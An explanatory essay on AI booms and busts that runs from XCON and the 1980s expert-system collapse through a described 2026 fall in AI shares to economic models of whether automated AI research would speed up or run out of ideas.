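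DEC then had six experts check the program's work on 50 orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and the company began using the program in January 1980. Carnegie Mellon called it R1, and DEC called it XCON. Haigh says it had 480 rules at first release. In *R1*, McDermott (1980) counts 772 rules in June 1980, of which 480 dealt with configuring computers and the rest contained the more general knowledge needed to apply them.

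After testing XCON on fifty orders, DEC expected it to soon get at least 90% of orders right. But between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups, and two of these, errors in the data entered and misunderstandings by the person reporting, were not XCON's fault. That leaves roughly 24% of orders with a mistake in XCON's rules or component descriptions, and fifty test orders had been far too few to expose these gaps.

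Some complaints were about things XCON did correctly. About a fifth of the orders reaching one factory were incomplete, and XCON added the missing parts, as its designers had intended. But the factory did not want to add parts without asking the customer, so it assembled what it could and telephoned them. XCON's diagrams, however, showed a machine the customer had not agreed to buy. McDermott and two DEC engineers added about 50 rules so that XCON would configure such orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without.

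XCON eventually became reliable. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. DEC claimed savings of more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system combined. Almost every textbook and magazine article about expert systems told the story.

### Why the upkeep grew

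XCON had about 850 rules at the end of 1980, 2,500 when Stephen Polit of DEC described it a few years later, and 6,200 by 1987. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that about half of the rules changed every year. That is around 3,100 rules, or 12 every working day.

DEC kept changing its products, and a change could make any of the four rules above outdated. Suppose the company introduces a disk drive with a built-in controller. Rule 1 still adds a separate controller, rule 3 adds a cabinet to hold it, and rule 4 adds a cable to connect the cabinet, so the customer is billed for three useless items. Someone who notices the extra cabinet has to trace the error back to rule 1, because rule 3 is correct.

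Tracing a mistake through XCON was much harder. On average, only about three rules could come directly before or after any given rule, which kept the connections manageable. But a typical order took more than 1,000 steps, so a mistake could show up hundreds of steps after the rule that caused it. Programmers could also change an old rule's effect without editing it. When two rules fitted the same situation, the engine chose the more specific one, so a new rule for a special case would override an older general rule, and the next programmer had to know about both. Yen, Juang and MacGregor add in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that the purpose of each rule was usually unclear in large rule bases.

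Rewriting XCON helped for a while. In 1980 McDermott's team rewrote it in a newer version of its programming language. This took about four months' work and reduced 750 rules to 500, even though the new program could do more. Within months, new features and corrections had made it larger than it was before the rewrite. By 1987 XCON had become increasingly difficult to change, so DEC was developing another language, RIME, for its successor.

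The people who did this work were expensive to train. Polit writes in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's first maintenance group, planned in 1980, had 12 people, most of them new to AI, and needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. DEC later gave trainees a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. This training was meant only to prepare them to support existing systems, not to do research. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems.

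DEC could afford these specialists. Even if each of the 59 cost $150,000 a year, a high figure for the time, the total would have been about $9 million, well below the lower estimate of XCON's savings. But DEC sold complicated machines in large numbers, and XCON relieved an expensive bottleneck. A company with a smaller problem might need nearly as many specialists to save much less money. Haigh argues that this ruined the market, because companies bought software to automate expertise and then found they had to hire new experts to maintain it, at wages that a shortage of AI specialists had driven up.

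### Lisp machines

AI researchers wrote most of their programs in Lisp, the language Lenat had used for AM. In Lisp a variable can hold a number and later a list, so the computer must keep checking what kind of object it is handling. An ordinary processor needed extra instructions for these checks. A Lisp machine was a workstation whose processor had circuits that did them at the same time as the main calculation. It also came with unusually good tools for writing and correcting large programs.

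Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., two companies that grew out of MIT, sold Lisp machines, as did Texas Instruments and Xerox. Their customers were mainly research laboratories and corporate AI groups. Meanwhile, Sun and Apollo were selling general-purpose workstations to a much larger market.

General workstations won because they had a much larger market. Designing a processor costs about the same whether a company sells a thousand or a hundred thousand, so the makers of general workstations could spend more on each new design and still charge less. Suppose a Lisp machine runs Lisp four times as fast as a general workstation at the same price. If general workstations double in speed every two years, they catch up in four years unless the Lisp machine's maker can keep pace. Senator writes that the specialized machines could not keep up with computers that had many more customers.

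Software also reduced the need for special processors. By late 1980 XCON, whose inference engine was written in Lisp, needed about 15 minutes of computing time per order on a VAX. DEC was having the engine rewritten in BLISS, an ordinary programming language, and timing studies suggested that an average order would then take about a minute and a half on the same computer. A tenfold speedup without new hardware left customers little reason to pay extra for a Lisp machine.

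Symbolics filed for bankruptcy protection in 1993. Two years later, a finance company bought its assets for about $535,000 and the shareholders got nothing, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's study of 914 AI companies, *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026).

### Breakthroughs on a timetable

Governments also invested in special hardware. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason with large bodies of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. It cost more than ¥50 billion, about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates. Its engineers built computers with many processors working in parallel to run programs written as statements of logic. The machines worked, but they could not converse as promised. Few people outside the project used them, and ordinary computers had meanwhile become fast and cheap.

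The project had more influence abroad than its results justified, because Feigenbaum and others presented it as an economic threat. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in television sets, and called for a national plan on the scale of the space shuttle program. Britain started its Alvey program, Europe started ESPRIT, and American companies pooled money in MCC, the consortium that paid for Cyc.

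DARPA's answer, the Strategic Computing Initiative, began in 1983 and cost about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA won Congress's support by promising direct military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. It assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and needed only better hardware, so it also paid for new chips and parallel supercomputers.

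B. Chandrasekaran, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, criticized this assumption in 1984, complaining that people looked at a few working systems and concluded that running 30,000 rules on a faster computer would solve the remaining problems. He thought the field's theories of how to organize and use knowledge were too weak for that. XCON supports his view, since its users' main difficulty was keeping thousands of rules correct, which a faster computer would not have fixed.

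DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Budget cuts under President Reagan had also reduced the program, and the agency's leaders shifted their computing money toward high-performance numerical calculation. Speech recognition still progressed well, and Carnegie Mellon's Navlab project provided a foundation for later self-driving cars. But both programs had failed to deliver the particular machines they had promised by the dates they had set.

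### The warning of 1984

The 1984 panel on AI winters met while the boom was still growing. Drew McDermott of Yale chaired it, and XCON's John McDermott, a different person, was also on the panel. In the published transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott asks the audience to imagine the worst that could happen in the next five years. The table compares his scenario with what followed.

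| Worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because autonomous vehicles fail | DARPA dropped the vehicle in 1987 and changed its priorities, though speech recognition did well |
| The Fifth Generation fails and Japan's government immediately leaves computing | The project missed its main goals, but the government funded it until 1992 |
| Every startup fails | Symbolics went bankrupt, but Carnegie Group and Inference, two leading expert system companies, lasted until other companies bought them in 1998 and 1999 |
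| Large companies lose interest | Many did, but DEC still had 59 people maintaining its systems in 1989 |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Funding fell in the United States but did not disappear, and it rose in South Korea |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did, choosing names such as "decision support" |

Drew McDermott's worst-case scenario identified nearly every part of the AI boom that was about to fail, though he told his audience that he thought neither it nor a milder version was very likely. Haigh writes that the apocalypse took place just as McDermott described, which is a little too strong, because the collapse was slower and less complete than the worst case.

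The other panelists disagreed about who might turn against AI. Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried about large companies. Many had set up AI groups and staffed them with people who had read a book on the subject. Schank expected that when these groups produced little, the companies' presidents would complain to the leaders of the Defense Department. John McDermott thought disappointed customers would just become better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA correctly expected a shakeout among the makers of AI computers and expert systems, but thought government funding, once started, was likely to continue.

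An audience member asked for examples of successful expert systems other than XCON, saying he could not see any. John McDermott listed several, including one that gave advice on drilling, but admitted he did not know how much their owners used them or how much money they saved. He expected a much longer list within a few years. The industry was selling a general method largely on the evidence of one well-documented success, at a company with unusual needs.

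Schank also thought that the boom was already harming research. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more science funding than scientists to give it to, because companies were hiring them as developers. He feared that students would come to believe that a doctorate meant building another expert system. Two years later, the same conference received 817 papers, about twice as many as in 1984. Its organizers reported rejecting those that merely applied existing technology (Kehler, Rosenschein and colleagues, 1986). A field can therefore have plenty of money and still make little progress if that money draws its best researchers into product development.

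### How large was the bust?

Attendance at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) fell 74% during the bust, from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993, according to Huxiu. *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*, written at the time, gives a similar 1986 figure of about 5,100. The 1993 figure comes from Huxiu alone, so it is less certain.

The AAAI conference recorded 5,588 paid attendees in 1988, the year after the market for Lisp machines collapsed, so attendance had not peaked in 1986. The exhibition was already shrinking, from 110 exhibitors in 1986 to 96 vendors in 1988, which means sellers were withdrawing before their potential customers did.

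Many of those who stopped coming were probably not researchers. In AAAI's 1988 survey, 22% of attendees described themselves as research scientists, professors, deans or teachers, which is 29% of those who gave an occupation. The rest were mostly engineers, managers, programmers and consultants. These percentages imply that about 1,200 to 1,650 researchers and teachers attended in 1988, and the total attendance reported for 1993 falls within that range. This is what one would expect if the business visitors had left and most of the scientists had stayed, but confirming it would require a similar survey for 1993.

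Other measures fell at different speeds. In 1989 AAAI started a separate conference for AI systems in use. It published 30 papers that year, 16 in 1993 and 18 in 1996. In Google's collection of English texts, the phrase "expert system" was as common as "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s, and both declined steeply in the 1990s. By 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak. No AI researcher won the Turing Award between 1995 and 2010.

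University teaching of AI, by contrast, expanded. The Association for Computing Machinery's 1968 model curriculum recommended AI only as an advanced option. Its 1991 curriculum, written with another professional society, made AI and robotics one of ten subjects that every computer science student should study, although for only nine lecture hours. Business investment and public interest therefore fell severely during the winter, while the number of people who knew how to do the research fell less.

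### A database and a peninsula

Relational databases show that a technology could begin much as expert systems did and still thrive. A relational database stores information in tables, such as one for customers and one for orders, and lets people ask for data without specifying how the computer should find it. Haigh says the idea, like expert systems, was bold and disputed at first. Researchers at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, built impressive prototypes, startups with close ties to universities sold the software, and pioneers of both relational databases and expert systems won Turing Awards. Oracle, the best-known database company, became one of the most successful businesses in the world.

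Customers bought both database software and expert system shells empty, but the shells were harder to fill. Companies already had lists of customers, orders and payments, which a clerk could type into a database. Filling a shell required a knowledge engineer to extract rules from specialists, who often could not state them until they saw a mistake. Senator adds that customers wanted finished products with the knowledge already inside, so the shells were not a viable business.

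Expert systems also tended to automate a small part of a job. Senator's example is medical diagnosis, which takes up only a little of a doctor's day, so even an excellent program saves little time. A database, by contrast, could become part of almost everything an office did. Oracle and other database companies eventually added rule processing to their products, where it was useful as one feature among many.

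In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh takes this as a sign that the usual history of AI is too Anglo-American. The growth also suggests that AI research had not run out of worthwhile problems, since a government that had not experienced the American boom could still find reasons to fund it. This evidence is limited, because a country new to a field can expand its research for years by learning what others already know.

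### Which cause did the most damage

The collapse of the Lisp machine makers cannot explain why customers gave up on expert systems. Cheaper general workstations could now run the same software, which should have helped those customers. Intellicorp ported its expert system tool to personal computers, and similar tools became available on ordinary workstations. If hardware cost had been the main obstacle, sales of expert systems should have grown as hardware got cheaper.

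Cuts in public funding hurt universities and military contractors most. Some of these cuts came from general pressure on the budget, but DARPA also shifted its funding after particular projects disappointed. Companies that had bought expert systems with their own money also lost interest, which a change in DARPA's policy alone would not have caused.

Exaggerated claims made the bust larger. John McDermott told the 1984 panel that AI people liked to say their systems were easier to build than conventional programs, and often shortened "easier" to "easy". Some managers probably concluded that an employee could learn the work in a one-day course. He trusted them to realize their mistake without blaming the technology. But a buyer who had planned for a one-day course and then had to pay for permanent specialist staff had good reason to cancel the project.

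The cost of writing and maintaining rules probably did the most damage. Customers had to pay it whatever hardware they used, and it kept expert systems from delivering what optimistic sellers had promised. It also explains why XCON could succeed while the industry failed, since few other companies saved enough by using an expert system to pay for its upkeep.

Skilled labor was scarcer in this episode than in the earlier ones, so automated researchers would have made a bigger difference. AI systems that could rewrite and test 12 rules a day could have done most of the DEC maintenance staff's work, and small companies could have afforded them too. The systems would still have needed human experts to recognize mistakes, at least until they had seen enough real orders. They could not have saved Symbolics from competitors with a hundred times its customers, and Cyc's millions of rules suggest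 that more labor alone would not have fixed brittleness. Cheap maintenance might even have delayed the alternatives to hand-written rules. Senator credits the high cost of those rules with pushing researchers toward machine learning, in the hope that programs could learn from data.

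## The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026: a funding shock in progress

By Huxiu's account, money has left AI as a whole only once, in the late 1980s. In autumn 2026 investors began to fear it would happen again. Nvidia, whose chips train and run most of the leading AI models, had reached a record value of about $5.7 trillion around the start of October. Its shares fell 47.5% between October 6 and November 20, Bomey reported in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). Over the same period the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 11.6%, and the Nasdaq, which contains more technology companies, fell 17.9%. Both indexes were in a correction, the term investors use for a drop of more than 10% from a recent high.

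Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on November 19, during the fall in AI shares, and raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale ever. It priced the shares at $83. They rose to $115.10 soon after trading opened but closed the next day at $88.91, 23% below that peak.

The market has since recovered a little, but unsteadily. On December 4 the Nasdaq fell another 2.4% to 24,187, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). That left the index about 12% below its October record.

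### Four causes and their dates

News reports give four reasons for the fall: a scandal at Nvidia, votes against data centers, tighter credit, and doubts about whether AI spending will pay off. The dates of these events help in judging how much each contributed, though nobody can divide a market fall exactly among its causes.

The scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came too late to have started the fall in AI shares. News broke on November 8 that Huang had admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials accuse of having ties to Chinese intelligence, which Huang disputes. By November 5 the Nasdaq was already 11.9% below its record, about two-thirds of the fall it had suffered by November 20. Huang left the company, and technology shares jumped when the board brought Huang back on November 23. They fell on each of the next two days, the first of which CNA's *Nvidia,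 Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026) records.

Nvidia has a more lasting problem with its accounts. Reuters reported on November 20 that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, was investigating them. Nvidia's shares were down 8.3% at one point on December 4, after a report that it would probably file its quarterly accounts late (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia plunges 8.3% as AI stocks trigger fresh Wall Street sell-off*, 2026).

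Politics fits the dates better, though not perfectly. In the midterm elections, voters overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on new data centers. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects these votes with the sell-off of November 5, when the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025. Advanced Micro Devices, Nvidia's main American competitor, lost 17.3%, and a maker of power equipment for data centers lost 7.5%. But the Dow Jones index had risen 3% on November 4, after the elections. Either investors took a day to notice the data center votes, or something else also worried them.

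Credit was already tightening before the elections. On October 30 the rating agency S&P Global lowered its outlook for Meta from stable to negative because of uncertainty about the company's spending and cash flow. Investors also expect the US central bank to raise interest rates in December. But interest rates did not trigger the worst day, November 5, since the yield on ten-year government bonds fell that day.

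Doubts about returns are probably the main cause of the fall. They go back furthest, to before the votes and the scandal, and they persisted after Huang's return. In October OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that 34% of fund managers in the bank's November survey named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to the world economy, up from 23% in October. Only 3% expected a recession, so they were not worried about the economy in general. Credit makes the doubts more urgent, because lenders want to know when they will be repaid.

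None of the four causes is a slowdown in AI research. In that respect the fall resembles the American funding cuts of the 1970s, which were due in large part to a war and a tight budget.

### Spending plans that kept rising

Plans to build data centers grew even as share prices fell. At the end of November the rating agency Moody's expected Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave to invest $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial site. The six companies generated $644 billion in cash after dividends in the twelve months to June, so they need to find roughly $156 billion elsewhere for 2026, mostly by borrowing. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts higher investment, partly because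 its six companies include SpaceX instead of CoreWeave.

The gap between these companies' investment and their operating cash flow, the money they bring in after running costs, is widening. S&P Global Market Intelligence collected analysts' forecasts for the five biggest of them, often called hyperscalers. After the companies reported results in the autumn, the analysts raised their forecasts of investment for fiscal years 2026 to 2028 by $189 billion, but their forecasts of operating cash flow by only $102 billion. 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026) reports that planned investment now uses up all of the operating cash flow for those three years. Analysts now expect the companies' combined net debt to reach $285 billion in 2028, about double the $141 billion forecast in August.

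These debt figures leave out most of what the companies have promised to pay. Moody's counted about $2.8 trillion of commitments that the five hyperscalers do not record as debt, up from $350 billion in 2023. 杨, in *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元*, breaks this down into $1.57 trillion of purchase contracts, more than $1 trillion of leases on data centers not yet in use, and $137 billion of guarantees for other companies' obligations. The hyperscalers will never have to pay some of this money, because a guarantor pays only if the other company fails to.

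Funding is one of several limits on building. Moody's expects shortages of chips and electricity to make it slower and more expensive in 2027, and the moratoriums could add to the delays. These shortages give research some protection from a small funding cut. If buyers want more chips than factories can make, losing a few buyers shortens the queue and lowers prices before it reduces the number of chips installed.

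In the same November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce lower investment within six months, and only 16% wanted companies in general to invest more, the lowest share since May 2020, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). A manager could expect at least one cut while thinking a cut at any particular company unlikely. If each of five companies had an independent 14% chance of announcing a cut, the chance of at least one would be 53%. Even if all six companies in the Moody's forecast cut their 2027 plans by 15%, they would still invest about $850 billion, more than in 2026.

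### How a share price reaches a laboratory

Nvidia's shareholders lost more than $2.5 trillion on paper, but almost none of that was money set aside for research. When shares change hands, the buyer pays the previous owner. A company receives money only when it sells new shares, so Anthropic keeps its $81.3 billion whatever happens to the price. A fall in share prices hurts companies that still need to raise money.

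OpenAI is one of them. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue reached $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. Revenue therefore covered 48% of its adjusted costs of about $20.9 billion, up from 40% in the second quarter, when revenue was about $6.7 billion and the loss was $10.1 billion. OpenAI's business is improving, but the amount it needs from investors is still growing. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) notes that the adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, and that an operating loss is not the same as cash spent.

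If OpenAI lost as much every quarter as it did in the third, it would lose $43.6 billion in a year. It could cover that loss by selling new shares. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and at that price it would have to sell about 3.5% of the company. If the valuation halved, it would have to sell about 7%. The existing owners would hate this, but the research could continue. The greater danger is that investors expect the price to keep falling and refuse to buy at all. OpenAI has already put off a public listing until 2027.

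**Debt.** Large companies can afford higher interest rates. *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (冀, 2026) describes how Amazon is arranging to borrow up to $80 billion against the hardware it buys. An extra percentage point of interest on the full $80 billion would cost $800 million a year, which is small beside the $220 billion Amazon plans to invest in 2026. Weaker borrowers are in more trouble. S&P Global Ratings thinks they could pay more and lose access to the market sooner, although lenders are unlikely to stop lending altogether in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026).

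OpenAI depends on such borrowers because other companies build many of the data centers it uses. At a site in Ohio planned for 8 gigawatts of computing, SoftBank's SB Energy pays for the construction, OpenAI rents the data center, and Nvidia supplies the chips and guarantees the lease. Nvidia's accounting troubles could therefore affect OpenAI's research even if OpenAI makes no mistakes, because the guarantee depends on Nvidia's ability to pay.

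Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have signed cloud contracts for $2.5 trillion of services that they have yet to deliver. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both lose money, account for about $998 billion of that, or 40%. Their combined revenue in the third quarter was about $27 billion, although Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full and OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. At that rate, their $998 billion of contracts equals about nine years of their revenue.

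If investors stopped funding OpenAI or Anthropic, the laboratory would have to renegotiate its contracts, and the cloud companies would lose income that they are borrowing against. They would then build less computing capacity for all their customers. Some cloud companies are also investors in the laboratories. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has put billions into Anthropic, which has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund warns that so many links of this kind could quickly spread one company's losses through the industry.

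If OpenAI could raise only half of the $10.9 billion it needed in the third quarter, it would have to cut costs by $5.45 billion, or 26%. If serving customers costs $7 billion (a figure chosen for illustration) and OpenAI protected all of that spending because those customers pay every month, the rest of the budget would have to shrink by 39%. Research would then take a bigger cut than the company as a whole, and the cut would take chips from AI researchers as well as from experiments.

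A laboratory cannot cut all of its research, though. OpenAI's growth in the third quarter came partly from new models, and customers can switch to a competitor quickly. I expect laboratories to keep working on the next model and cut speculative work first, though speculative work sustained neural network research before 2012. Automated research could soften the cut by reducing the number of chips needed to serve customers, which would free chips for experiments.

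### Who pays, compared with the 1970s and 1980s

| | 1970s | 1980s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources of money | ARPA in the US, one research council in Britain | Companies buying expert systems, DARPA, Japan's trade ministry | Cloud companies, shareholders, lenders, customers |
| Paying customers | Almost none | Many, but few saved enough to cover the upkeep | More than 100 million paying users at OpenAI alone |
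| What a bust leaves behind | People, papers, programs | People, and tools that ran on ordinary computers | Trained models, chips, data centers, people |

AI now has several major funders, so no single official could set off cuts like those that followed Lighthill's 1973 survey of British AI. But having several funders protects a field only if they don't all cut back together, and the funders of 2026 are linked by ownership, supply deals and guarantees. Five companies do most of the investing. If they all decided in the same quarter that they had built enough, AI would be almost as exposed to a loss of funding as it was when it depended on ARPA.

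Customers make a bigger difference. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter and now make up about half of its revenue. Expert systems also had business customers but lost them, so whether customers are still paying a few years later is better evidence than how many there are during a boom.

### Models, chips and the electricity bill

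Symbolics left little of value when it failed, but today a failed AI company usually becomes part of a larger one. Huxiu counts six developers of leading models that have stopped operating independently, and larger companies absorbed all six. Buyers often take on the staff and technology without buying the company. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.ai's technology and hire its founders. Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and Disney offered $20 million for its remaining assets.

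Trained models and chips both survive a bankruptcy, although newer chips gradually make old ones uneconomic. Running them takes electricity, and a site that drew 8 gigawatts around the clock would use about 70 million megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, that would cost $4.2 billion, not counting repairs and staff. This is a tenth of OpenAI's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but far less than the chips cost to buy. Creditors who took over such a site would lose less by renting it out cheaply than by switching it off.

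A bust could therefore make computing power cheaper for anyone who still had money. Neural network research once benefited from chips that gamers had paid for, and researchers might similarly benefit from chips bought by investors who had lost their money. But the most likely buyers are the big cloud companies, which could use the chips to serve customers.

### A bust or a correction

Past technology booms suggest that a bust is likely. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) covers about 200 booms that required heavy construction, such as nuclear power in the 1970s. Three in four ended in a bust, and in those busts share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of the peak. Nvidia's shares fell by most of that amount in less than seven weeks, although a single company's shares usually swing more than a whole industry's. AI also has two features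 in common with the earlier busts: investors can buy shares in companies that work only on the new technology, and outside money, much of it debt, pays for the construction.

Warren and Gildea also found that companies in past busts had built ahead of paying customers, whereas revenue from AI infrastructure currently covers an estimated 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers in service. But to cover the data centers planned for the next two years, that revenue has to grow by 64% a year, or 2.7 times in total. OpenAI's revenue grew faster than that in the year to September, though The Wall Street Journal reported in December that the company was behind its own targets for the fourth quarter.

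Those who expect a correction think the fall will be good for AI. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, argues that companies have been buying AI out of fear of falling behind, and that skeptical investors will push them toward profitable uses. This is a convenient view for someone who sells AI consulting, as Stringham does, but some evidence suggests that research can continue through a fall in investment. Worldwide private investment in AI fell 28% between 2021 and 2023, from $145.4 billion to $104.3 billion, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during that drop. By 2025 investment had reached $344.7 billion. The comparison is limited because venture capital funded a larger share of AI then, and venture capitalists, unlike lenders, cannot demand repayment on a fixed date.

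As of early December 2026, the evidence fits a correction better than a bust. Share prices have fallen a long way, but the large companies have raised their investment plans, lenders are still lending, and Anthropic completed a record share sale in one of the worst weeks. A bust would probably begin with the weaker cloud companies and the laboratories that depend on them, and leave more of the research with companies such as Alphabet that have large profits from other businesses. The next important evidence comes in late January and February, when the cloud companies report their results and usually say how much they plan to spend in the year ahead.

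## Would automated research run out of ideas?

A laboratory with secure funding can still stall if its researchers run out of worthwhile things to try. This happened to rule-based translation in the 1960s, and hand-written rules were heading the same way in the 1980s. Automated research would supply far more researchers, but they may not be enough if each discovery is harder than the last. Economists have studied this trade-off in other industries for decades, and several groups have now applied their standard equation to AI.

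### More researchers, harder ideas

The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the quality of AI software, often measured by how little computing power it needs to do a given job. dA/dt is the speed at which A improves.
- L is the amount of research labor.
- δ (delta) is how productive each researcher is.
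- λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers can improve A by the same percentage every year. The higher it is, the faster that percentage falls.

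Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%, so a human laboratory has to keep hiring to hold that rate constant.

AI researchers change this because better software also means more labor. If A measures how efficiently AI researchers run, a laboratory with fixed computing power C can run C · A of them. Replacing L with C · A gives a growth rate of δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). Research speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The table shows two cases, both with λ = 0.6.

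| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate per doubling of A | up 7% | down 13% |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | twice the original | a quarter of the original |
| Time for ten doublings, if the first takes six months | 3.7 years | 10 years |
| λ/β | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 1 + λ − β | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The last two rows are included because authors use the letter r for both quantities. Chan and colleagues define r as λ/β, while Ord defines it as 1 + λ − β. Both cross 1 when λ equals β but otherwise differ, so an r of 1.2 from one author and an r of 1.1 from another may represent the same forecast. From here on, r means λ/β, the returns to research effort.

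### What the estimates say

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubles twice while effort doubles once, r is 2.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collect such comparisons in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The central values include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. For AI software as a whole they guess 1 to 4, using their judgment to allow for gains that the data miss, such as better ways of using a model after training. They make another judgment call in lowering the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a laboratory with fixed hardware, because past researchers' computing power for experiments grew every year.

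*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for the research group Epoch AI, measured effort by counting published papers. Its central values for three subfields ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The value was highest for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The interval was 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards.

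Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way. They use the average λ (1.40) and β (1.01) from Ho and Whitfill's three subfields. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, as if they never duplicated each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone.

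Even with a reliable ratio, we would know only whether research speeds up, not how quickly. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, the tenfold increase would take about three years instead of a year and a half. It would also require software to improve by a factor of roughly a million instead of about 360, so progress would be more likely to hit a limit first.

Counting papers is also a crude way to measure effort. The count for language models leaves out computer vision, although the transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, borrowed an important technique from vision research. Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure, the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget. Their figures for this measure imply an r of about 0.95, or less if experiments keep needing more computing power.

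Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, measures progress by the computing power needed to run a model. Most earlier estimates used the computing power needed to train one, which is less suitable because the number of AI researchers a laboratory can employ depends on the power needed to run them. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The paper adds a second condition, that AI must also take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and finds it easier to meet. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an acceleration, because the simulations draw on noisy historical data.

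So r could easily be on either side of 1. If it is a little below 1, research would slow gradually rather than suddenly stop. Eth and Davidson give an example with an r of 0.7, in which AI software takes a month to double in quality the first time. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. A laboratory in this position might not notice for some time that its progress was slowing.

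### One paradigm near its end

The main objection to all these estimates is that they describe a period when researchers could abandon a method that had stopped working. The equation treats β as a constant, but if a paradigm is nearly exhausted, β rises, and an r measured in more productive years no longer applies.

A few large changes of method have contributed a lot to past progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance about 20,000-fold in nine years, and that the transformer accounted for a factor of seven. That is about 20% of the progress, counted in doublings. Without it, an r of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5, and an r of 1.2 to just below 1. Smaller changes have also contributed unequally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual changes on small models and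 found that a handful produced most of the gains, while many contributed little.

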